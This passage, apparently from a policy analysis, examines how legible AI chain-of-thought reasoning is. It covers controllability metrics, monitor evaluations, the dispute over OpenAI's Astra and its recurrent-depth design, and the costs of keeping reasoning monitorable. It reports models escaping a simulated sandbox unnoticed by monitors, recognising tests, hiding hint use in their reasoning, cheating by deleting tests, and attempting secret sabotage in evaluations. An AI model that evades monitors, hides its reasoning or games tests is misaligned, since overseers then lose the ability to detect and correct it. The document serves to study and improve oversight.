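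Much of the growth seems to come from the first stage of training. Developers track progress in that stage by a model's perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study OpenAI published in November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that lower perplexity improved reasoning without a chain of thought, as did some design changes. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collected further evidence and also found a strong correlation.

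A developer could hardly promise to stop lowering perplexity, because that is the purpose of that stage of training. But the developer knows a model's perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, so it could use this as an early warning and test no-CoT capability before going further.

A 40-minute horizon does not mean that a model can plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage unobserved, because competition problems are short and self-contained, while serious misbehaviour by an agent usually takes many steps and requires reacting to events along the way. The minutes are also estimates of difficulty, and a model may be much better at hidden reasoning in mathematics than in other areas.

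The measure can also understate the danger, because evaluators may not find the instructions or training that bring out a model's full ability. A developer that wants a low score has little reason to look for them. And no-CoT capability shows only what a model could do without writing out its reasoning. A model may write its reasoning out by habit even if it could do very well without it, and less capable models may still leave out the part that matters.

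### CoT controllability

A monitor is less useful if the model can control what the monitor reads. OpenAI's March 2026 study measured this ability with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a problem from an existing test, in a subject such as science or programming, with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The score was the share of chains of thought that followed the instruction.

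OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The reasoning of these models often included a statement that they were breaking the instruction, but they continued to break it. Telling them they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI also used an automated search for prompts to make models more controllable, but the gains carried over poorly to new kinds of instruction.

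Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* says the 13 models came from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The study did not examine whether training a model specifically to control its reasoning could raise the scores, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

The March study suggested that ordinary further training would help. Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, but longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both lowered the score. In one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, the score fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. A reader could have concluded that the training most responsible for recent progress was also making chains of thought harder to manipulate.

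The November study overturned that conclusion. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on text generated by other models. The study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business publication Инк. By then, the score for OpenAI's models had risen from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 60.9% for Astra on chains of thought of similar length, Financial Express reported in *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

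Both findings can be true. The tenfold fall came from a single small model, and the November result shows only that reinforcement learning can raise controllability. The content of the training may explain the difference. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone rewards right answers, while frontier training also rewards following instructions, and that skill might carry over to the reasoning. This is a guess, but whatever the cause, we cannot tell from how much reinforcement learning a developer uses whether its models' reasoning is becoming easier to manipulate.

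Controllability is also only an indirect measure of whether a model would hide dangerous reasoning. The test measures whether a model obeys a user's instruction about its reasoning, but a dangerous model would have to decide for itself to hide something, know what would alarm a monitor, and still finish its task. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, according to Инк. A low score does not prove that a model is safe either, since it may leave out important information without trying to.

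The length of the reasoning also affects the score. UK AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to do so when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reported. A developer could get a lower score just by testing longer chains of thought. A promise that uses this measure needs to specify the length, the instructions and the model's reasoning settings.

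### Testing what a monitor catches

The other measures help explain why monitoring might fail. To find out whether it does fail, an evaluator has to give a monitor a record of what a model did and check what the monitor detects. OpenAI built its December 2025 evaluation suite for this purpose. It has 13 evaluations covering 24 environments (the settings in which a model works on its tasks), and they are of three types:

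- In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint to the prompt. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
- In a process evaluation, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of several theorems. Experts list them, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used.
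- In an outcome-property evaluation, researchers can reliably check some property of the result, such as whether a model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict that property.

Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Scores were very low, however, on a test of whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline in monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might produce one.

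The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. More capable monitors caught more, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more if it could see the chain of thought. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. This improved detection, but less so if the monitor saw only the model's replies and not the new reasoning behind them. A promise that holds the monitor constant should also hold the follow-up questions constant, because they could raise the score even if the original reasoning became less informative.

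OpenAI's g-mean² score is useful for comparing models, but monitors with similar scores can produce very different numbers of false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 agent runs involve misbehaviour. The monitor from the earlier example, which catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent runs, scores 0.72. It would catch 90 of the bad runs but also flag 19,980 innocent ones, far more than most teams could investigate. A monitor that catches 73% and clears 99% has almost the same score but would flag only 999 innocent runs. Developers should publish both percentages as well as the score.

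An average monitorability score can also stay the same while the most important information disappears. In its review of OpenAI's accidental grading of chains of thought, Redwood Research described a possible case in which a model learns not to mention misaligned goals but otherwise reasons as before. The model's score would not change, because the tests don't check whether it mentions such goals.

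Tests that use hints also probably exaggerate how often a model's reasoning is misleading, because a hint can shape the reasoning without being named in it. In April 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These low rates are a reason for concern, but Exame also describes work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava in which, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed on other measures.

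### Reasoning, actions or both

Evaluators can learn more by running the same monitor on the reasoning alone, the actions alone, and both together. The reasoning-only result is the best test of legibility, because evidence from the actions cannot make up for uninformative text. Running the monitor on both is closer to how developers monitor in practice. The difference between the combined and actions-only results shows how much the reasoning adds.

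A monitor can miss more violations when it sees the reasoning. In a simulated security test by UK AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought, Exame reported. OpenAI's system card did not give the number of records or explain the result. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. UK AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots.

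This is one comparison in one simulation, and it conflicts with OpenAI's broader results from 2025. But it does show that a developer should not assume adding the chain of thought always helps, and that evaluators should use monitors from more than one model family.

The actions-only result also matters because developers will have to rely much more on watching what models do if reasoning becomes unreadable. UK AISI's findings suggest that this fallback is getting weaker too. The institute tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach) without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts, 凤凰网 reported, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. An even newer model, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT,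 succeeded in 32%.

These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% measures how well monitoring works against a model that tries to escape, while the 16% also reflects how often this model was willing to try. A developer has to specify in its promise which figure it means, or it could switch to the more flattering one. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

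### When models know about the test

All of these tests are harder to interpret if the model recognises them. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when it told them about a monitor.

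Models are less likely to write that they might be in an evaluation during real use. In another OpenAI study from November, six models wrote this in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%, Exame reported.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better in it. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models which often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Test results may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often a model will misbehave. This favours promises that compare a new model with an older one on the same tests, as long as both recognise the tests about equally often.

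### The trend across developers

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models, according to 凤凰网. UK AISI, which has tested models from several developers before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make them monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

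The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. Pachocki and colleagues, who work at a developer, reached a similar view. They called no-CoT capability and CoT controllability imperfect proxies, but concluded from them that models' chains of thought will become harder to monitor as the models become more intelligent.

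### What the measures mean for a promise

The November study helps explain how monitorability can fall even when a developer keeps a promise about training practice. OpenAI could avoid directly optimising its models' chains of thought and still lower a model's perplexity, change its design, expand reinforcement learning on its answers, and train it on text from older models. The study linked each of these changes to higher no-CoT capability or higher controllability in at least some cases.

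The promise never to reward the reasoning text could also rule out a way to repair legibility. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's output. Monitorability improved in all three models tested, which had become less monitorable for different reasons. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, since that might teach the model to fool it. If the method also works on frontier models, a developer might have to choose between legible reasoning and keeping its promise. The promise could permit such training if an outside evaluator first confirms the improvement on tests that the developer did not use in training.

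A promise about outcomes avoids these problems, but it needs a named test and a threshold. Each measure supports a different kind of limit:

| Measure | When the developer can know it | What a promise could say |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Before training | No new model will have more than twice the depth of a named open model, under a published counting rule. |
| No-CoT capability | During training | If a model solves problems above a set number of minutes without written reasoning, the developer will pause training until it has tested other monitoring methods. |
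| CoT controllability | Once the model produces reasoning | If the score passes a set level at a stated reasoning length, the developer will not rely on the chain of thought alone as evidence of safety. |
| Share of misbehaviour caught | Before internal use or release | The reasoning-only score will not fall below a fixed level, and the developer will publish the results for all three monitor views. |

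A limit on depth is the easiest to keep, because the developer chooses the design. Redwood Research suggests that developers with secret designs report depth as a multiple of a public model's, so they need not reveal the design. The share of misbehaviour caught is closest to what the public needs to know, but the developer learns it only after spending most of a model's budget. A strong promise would therefore include both measures.

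The test also needs enough cases to distinguish a real decline from chance. The draft promise suggested earlier for OpenAI allows a drop of 0.05 from Astra's score. Suppose two models are equally monitorable, and a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent cases for both. With 100 cases of each kind, their measured scores could easily differ by as much as 0.12 by chance. With 1,000 of each, the difference would usually stay within about 0.04. With the smaller test, a developer could blame a real decline on chance, or break its promise through bad luck. The promise should therefore state both the threshold and the number of cases, and the developer should set them before it sees the new model's results.

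## The dispute over OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026

OpenAI had set no public threshold for legible reasoning when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. When a news report suggested that the company had adopted a less legible design, outsiders had no agreed test to apply, and researchers spent the next few days arguing over a few sentences from OpenAI's staff.

### The report and the alarm

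The dispute began on September 1 with The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026). Citing a person with knowledge of Astra's development, the technology news site reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, which improved the model's performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The article described this limitation as not necessarily a significant problem in Astra, and reported that OpenAI was restricting the technique to keep the written reasoning legible. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were more worried that other developers would take the technique much further.

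The first reactions were more alarmed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

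Greenblatt, who had done most of the transcript analysis in that investigation, thought the news might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt recognised that Astra's use of the technique seemed limited, but worried more that OpenAI would keep adding loops until its models did nearly all their reasoning in internal numbers.

Some of the alarm came from confusion about the technique. Kahn wrongly described a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer. As the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka explained, the model can still write out its reasoning. Reusing layers adds computation before each token, just as extra ordinary layers would. A looped model may need to write out less of its reasoning, but so may a larger model.

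### Pachocki's reply

Pachocki answered on September 2, within hours of the report, that the "depth of the computation graph" of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, for example, Astra could do at most 240 layers' worth of processing before writing its next token, far less than the thousands of layers that critics feared.

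OpenAI was less clear about whether the original report was right. Kahn reported that several of its researchers said the company had limited its use of looped transformers, which implies that it used them to some extent. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reported that OpenAI disputed The Information's reporting and said it had not intended Astra to write out less of its reasoning. Gizmodo noted that on the day of the report, the company had promised to release the model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

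Pachocki's reply reassured some critics about Astra. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had said the report would be very bad if true. He welcomed the reply as great news and called the increase in opaque serial depth minor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the group, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers.

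All three still worried about where the technique might lead. A developer that wants a deeper ordinary model has to run the extra layers throughout training. With a looped model, it can do most of the training with few loops and add more later. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), researchers have already done this on a small scale, training an experimental model called Huginn with an average of 32 loops and then running it with 64. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris feared that OpenAI could do the same with its own models.

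The same post gives some reason to doubt that developers will want many more loops soon. Its author guessed that Astra uses three or four. According to a research summary that an AI model compiled for the post, the largest looped models use fewer loops than Huginn: Ouro uses four, and the even larger Loopie uses two. For now, extra computing power may help more in a bigger model than in more loops. But one research result could change that, and a developer might not announce it.

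Greenblatt remained worried after the launch for another reason. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote on September 3 that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems without writing out any of its reasoning. A limit on depth is less reassuring if the model can solve such problems within it.

### What the system card showed

OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3. Six months earlier, OpenAI had found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". The new results were much worse:

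| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT controllability, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| CoT controllability (UK AISI) | not reported | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (UK AISI) | not reported | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

In OpenAI's test, Astra led on all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction. UK AISI's percentages are higher, so the two rows are not comparable, but both show a large rise from Sol to Astra.

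UK AISI defined its no-CoT horizon as the difficulty at which a model solves half the problems. It warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's result, because if the test problems or close copies of them were in the training data, the model could have partly recalled answers instead of working them out. The institute later estimated the horizon at about 40 minutes (see the previous section).

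UK AISI also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, though it could generally follow the text. It had little time and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

The monitor OpenAI uses in practice has access to a model's reasoning, actions and outputs. In OpenAI's own general monitorability tests, a monitor with the same access did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths. But when OpenAI instructed Astra to commit sabotage secretly, a specialised monitor with that access caught almost every attempt. Neither Astra nor Sol could complete a hidden task unnoticed if it required a lot of written reasoning. The text therefore still revealed much of what mattered on hard tasks, and monitorability fell most on tasks that Astra could do with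 little or no reasoning.

OpenAI justified the release mainly by Astra's better behaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But a monitor that misses more misbehaviour also raises fewer flags, and OpenAI reported in the same system card that monitoring had become less reliable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected that some of OpenAI's evidence of good behaviour came from reading Astra's reasoning, which had become a weaker guide.

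Apollo Research also tested the model before release. In 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to the card that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable, and that readers should consider the limits of monitoring.

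### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki's essay "An Alien Mind," published on September 6, three days after the system card, explains why OpenAI cares about legible reasoning. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations, so they have to check by observation. Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was the company's "primary bet" for doing so, because it lets researchers observe the part of a model's ability that comes from reasoning in text.

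Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI could rely on this method less and less, because supervised messages were now mixed with the reasoning, and models were getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at working without it. Pachocki still hoped to improve the method, but expected confidence in monitoring to become a bottleneck for AI progress in general.

Pachocki concluded in the essay that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, but also thought there was a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, because defenders would need them against dangerous AI built by others. A developer could use that argument to justify going ahead with a less legible model,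 though Pachocki warned against treating it as an excuse for recklessness.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described the essay as part of a wider pattern of AI leaders asking governments and rivals for restraint they do not believe they can safely exercise alone. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI still began supplying Astra to a limited set of organisations the day after the essay appeared, and said paying subscribers would get it within days.

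Some of Pachocki's colleagues disagreed about how important it was to protect legible reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued that it was too fragile to be a principle, and that any safety strategy built on it would eventually fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that this was no reason to break something useful before a replacement existed. OpenAI's promise could weaken if people who share Achiam's view gain more influence over the company's research.

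### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI attributed the change mainly to greater capability. It wrote in the system card that it was "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not explain the rise in controllability, which tended to accompany higher capability without a chain of thought. It also considered significant direct grading of the reasoning unlikely. Korbak, the first author of the 2025 position paper, was working at OpenAI at the time and went further on social media, writing that the company believed the whole drop in monitorability came from a jump in intelligence, not from architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

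The system card denies only that architecture caused the rise in controllability, which is a narrower denial than Korbak's. Recurrent depth would be more likely to affect no-CoT capability, because it gives a model more processing before each token. OpenAI's November study, described in the previous section, found that some design changes improve no-CoT capability. Architecture and greater capability also overlap as explanations, because if loops make a model more capable in a single pass, a decline caused by greater capability is partly caused by the loops.

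Mowshowitz argued that the decline was too large for capability gains alone to explain. Based on Astra's general ability, Mowshowitz would have expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes. The earlier trend supports this view. Gould and colleagues found that such horizons had roughly doubled each year. At that rate, the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, a factor of 8.6, would take about three years, but OpenAI released Sol and Astra in the same year. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different tests, and contamination may explain part of the jump.

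Mowshowitz also pointed out that Astra's reasoning became more controllable during reinforcement learning, whereas in OpenAI's March study this training had made reasoning less controllable. Greater intelligence doesn't obviously explain the reversal. Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might have accidentally exposed the reasoning to graders, as Anthropic had, or that the training data now contained many discussions of how developers monitor reasoning.

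Finally, Mowshowitz argued that monitorability fell most on tests where honest reasoning would be incriminating. This is partly right. When OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length, a gap remained on a test of destructive actions, as Mowshowitz would predict. But a gap also remained on a test of whether a patient's opinion had influenced a medical answer, where honest reasoning would be less obviously incriminating.

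These arguments show that OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, but they don't show that recurrent depth is the missing cause. Training that seems unrelated to monitorability could also be a cause. In another study from November, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) trained open models to reason in the voices of different characters. The models became better at controlling their reasoning and less monitorable, although the training included no examples of hiding anything. The study did not test Astra or its architecture, so it did not settle the dispute.

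OpenAI could do more to settle the dispute by training three small models on the same data: an ordinary one, one with loops, and one with enough extra ordinary layers to match the looped model's depth. If the looped and deeper models were both harder to monitor than the ordinary one, and by the same amount, depth would be the likely cause, whether or not it came from loops. If only the looped model were harder to monitor, the loops would be the cause. If neither were harder to monitor, OpenAI's account would be much more convincing, though small models may not behave as Astra does.

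The cause determines which promise would have helped. If OpenAI's architecture or a training mistake was responsible, a stricter promise about design or training might have prevented the decline. If greater capability alone was responsible, every developer will lose legible reasoning as its models improve, even if it keeps such promises. The only useful promise would then be to hold back models whose reasoning is too hard to monitor. Mowshowitz considered the capability explanation the worst case and hoped that OpenAI was wrong.

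### What OpenAI had promised, and what outsiders could check

OpenAI kept its promise not to train directly on the chain of thought, as far as the company could tell. It also kept its promise to report controllability.

OpenAI had never promised to avoid recurrent depth or to preserve any particular level of monitorability. Adler's red line was an informal norm among researchers, and the closest thing to a written version was the 2025 position paper. TNW (2026) pointed out that Pachocki and at least one researcher from Greenblatt's organisation had co-written it. The paper also cited the research on recurrent depth that OpenAI's technique reportedly resembled.

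The paper had recommended that developers use their system cards to explain any decision to adopt a design that people could not monitor. Astra's card mentioned architecture only to say that it had not caused the rise in controllability, and the public learned about the design from a leak. OpenAI could reply that the recommendation did not apply because Astra's reasoning was still mostly readable, but a disclosure norm is of little use if developers apply it only to models that are already unreadable.

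Outsiders could not check Pachocki's main reassurance. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so even an exact multiple of it would not have given them a figure. They also did not know how many loops Astra used or whether OpenAI had trained it to work with more. Redwood Research has since proposed that companies disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow, and its counting rule could replace Pachocki's phrase with a number.

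The scope of the phrase was also unclear. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can use results for earlier tokens only from the layers beneath it, which limits how long the unwritten computation can become. In some looped designs, the first pass over a new token could use results from the last pass over the previous token. The computation could then continue from token to token without passing through the text, and a depth figure calculated for a single token would not include the steps carried over from earlier tokens.

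One independent tester looked for signs of this by giving OpenAI's models chains of simple arithmetic to do without written reasoning. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as Sol's and seven times as long as GPT-4's. The result does not contradict Pachocki, because better training might explain it, but nobody outside OpenAI could rule out the other explanation.

Outside evaluators had more access than the public, but it was patchy. Apollo could see Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It couldn't see Sol's, so it compared Astra's awareness of evaluations with that of the older GPT-5.5 instead. UK AISI found that the reasoning summaries OpenAI gives users were missing for up to 80% of some long tasks. OpenAI had no plans to offer customers a version of Astra with reasoning switched off, which may be sensible for safety but makes Astra's results without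 chain of thought harder to reproduce.

### How a mistaken belief could have started a race

Pachocki said he replied so quickly to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The fear was reasonable. Suppose a rival will accept the drawbacks of keeping its models' reasoning legible only as long as OpenAI does. Because it cannot inspect OpenAI's training, it may wrongly conclude that OpenAI has switched to unreadable reasoning and start building such a model itself. OpenAI would then have real evidence that a rival had abandoned legibility, and a reason to do the same.

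Such a race would be hard to reverse. Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, warned that developers would find it very expensive to return to natural language once their models and agents worked in internal numbers. A correction therefore has to reach rivals before they commit to a new design, and they have to believe it. Pachocki's correction was fast enough, and several well-informed critics found it credible, but rivals could verify it no better than those critics could.

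Even the accurate parts of the story could have encouraged rivals. The Information had reported that recurrent depth improved a frontier model, and Kahn added that in some studies looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Achiam objected to news reports about technical methods because they help capabilities spread. But secrecy made the rumours harder to correct. OpenAI could have reduced both problems by publishing a figure for Astra's depth without explaining how it achieved the gains.

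Neither of OpenAI's main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, appears to have said publicly whether it uses recurrent depth or would rule it out. Nanda's remarks were personal. Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, but that does not show whether it uses loops. Some smaller developers have been more open. Raschka compared the claims about Astra with Nanbeige 4.2, a model with repeated layers that anyone can download and inspect.

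## When a developer has reason to keep the promise although a rival may not

OpenAI's rivals could not verify Pachocki's reassurance about Astra, so they had to plan their own models without knowing how much legibility OpenAI had given up. A developer in that position has to weigh what it would gain and lose by giving up legible reasoning, and what it expects its rivals to do.

### The monitorability tax

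In its December 2025 evaluation, OpenAI studied part of what a developer may have to give up to keep the promise. It trained a family of models that differed about a hundredfold in pretraining compute, the computing power used in the first stage of training, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which determine how long a model thinks before answering, and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they performed equally well.

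Smaller models that thought for longer were generally easier to monitor than larger models that thought briefly. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can stay out of the text. A developer that planned to run a large model at low effort could therefore run a smaller one at higher effort and get similar capability with better monitorability. The developer would need more computing power each time someone used the model, and would give up the slightly better performance that the large model could have reached with that extra power.

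OpenAI called this sacrifice the monitorability tax. The term can also cover any other capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to keep a model monitorable, including what it would have gained from a design with unreadable reasoning.

OpenAI gave no single figure for the tax. It trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. It measured capability on the kinds of task used in training, so the trade-off may be different elsewhere. It also ignored waiting time, which matters to customers. But the results suggest that a developer can gain some monitorability without redesigning its models. Most of Astra's decline came from shorter chains of thought, for example, so OpenAI might recover part of the loss by using more compute for longer ones.

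Better training could also lower the tax. On three benchmarks, Bakker and Anwar's method for repairing monitorability also helped monitors predict the safety-related behavior of models whose monitorability was intact. If the method works on frontier models, developers could keep the same level of monitorability with a smaller tax.

### What developers gain from loops

Research on looped transformers gives the best public evidence of what a developer gives up by limiting recurrent depth. A looped model usually beats an ordinary model with the same number of parameters, but this comparison can be misleading because the looped model also does more computation. A developer needs to know whether it could use that computing power better, such as by training a larger model.

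On one careful estimate, a developer could have reason to avoid looping a model's layers, because separate layers improve performance more for the same compute. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 small models and found that running a block of layers r times was worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Running a block four times was therefore worth about 1.9 blocks but took as much compute as four. One looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. A better way of passing information between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, still below the 1 at which looping would break even.

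Looping does better in a mixture-of-experts model, a common design that stores many specialised blocks, called experts, but runs only a few for each token. A developer can therefore add experts without adding much computation. In *SMELT* (2026), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University ran the middle half of a model's layers twice, made the model narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to replace the lost parameters. The looped models needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well. On a training run that cost $1 billion, this would save $68 million to $180 million.

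Looping can also save training time without saving computation. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped model of 20 billion parameters with an ordinary one of 30 billion, giving both the same training time on the same hardware. The looped model fell behind at first but overtook the ordinary one after about 600 billion of the 800 billion training tokens. It did roughly 42% more computation in the same time because it needed less memory and so used the hardware more efficiently.

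These savings have limits. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) found that each extra loop helped less than the one before, and that the total gain levelled off. With equal training compute, their looped model matched an ordinary one about twice its size on reasoning tests, but it averaged 46.9% across all 14 benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for the larger model. It also used up to 1.8 times as much computing power to run, which a company with many customers would have to pay for every day.

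The SMELT researchers concluded that two loops were the best choice, as did Gao and colleagues. In one of SMELT's examples, a 12-layer model runs 18 layers' worth of processing, which is 1.5 times its depth without loops. Even running every layer twice would only double the depth. On this evidence, a developer could take most of the measured gain and still keep a promise to limit depth to twice that of an ordinary model.

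Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds at the frontier. Chen and colleagues' comparison was one of the largest, and it used about 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train each model. Frontier developers use thousands of times as many. The result for larger models is also unclear from the formula they fitted to their results, because the best number of loops rises with the amount of training computation but falls as the active part of the model grows. According to the formula, adding experts is better than adding loops when memory is plentiful, as it is for a large company.

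A related worry is that a developer could keep its promise for years and then quickly add loops to a finished model. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) tested this at Microsoft in *There Is No Free Loop*. They added loops to existing models, which made each token take 25% to 29% more computation, and compared the looped models with copies given the same training without loops. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, improved from 44.2% to 48.3% on two mathematics tests. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not improve significantly, and one method reduced a model's average score from 60.3% to 51.0%.

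A developer with an ordinary large model probably can't convert it quickly into a useful looped one, because successful conversions have taken tens of billions of tokens of further training, even for small models. That training would give outsiders some time to notice. A developer that already trains with loops can more easily add extra ones, but *Parcae* (2026) provides evidence that the benefit of adding loops after training levels off.

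### What they might gain from reasoning without text

Full latent reasoning could be worth much more, but it has mostly disappointed so far. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier methods did worse than written reasoning in models above 1 billion parameters, and that the gap grew with model size. The paper's method closed the gap in a model with 3 billion parameters and made the thinking phase 2.5 to 6.9 times faster.

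Customers notice speed more than savings in training, so a speed gain like this would be harder to turn down. But the result comes from one small model, and the method matched written reasoning without surpassing it. The researchers could also translate much of the model's internal reasoning back into words, probably because they had trained each internal step to correspond to a written one. Latent reasoning of this kind might remain partly legible, but a developer that dropped the written steps from training in search of further gains could easily lose that legibility.

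Estimates of the eventual gain from unreadable reasoning are little more than guesses. In an informal 2025 poll of people working on technical AI safety, the median answer was that it would be 10 times as efficient as legible reasoning by the time AI reached human level, but the answers varied enormously. The size of the gain matters more than anything else in judging a promise. A developer might reasonably give up 10% of its efficiency for legibility, but it would be unwise to rely on a voluntary promise to give up a tenfold improvement.

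### What a developer gets from reading its own models

Legible reasoning also has commercial value to the developer, most immediately because it helps find faults. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat its way to a high score, and a model that cheats in training may also cheat a paying customer. Its answer may look correct while its reasoning shows that it deleted a test or guessed. OpenAI found this kind of decline only when it searched its past chains of thought after the attack on Hugging Face, but it could have used the same evidence to build a better product.

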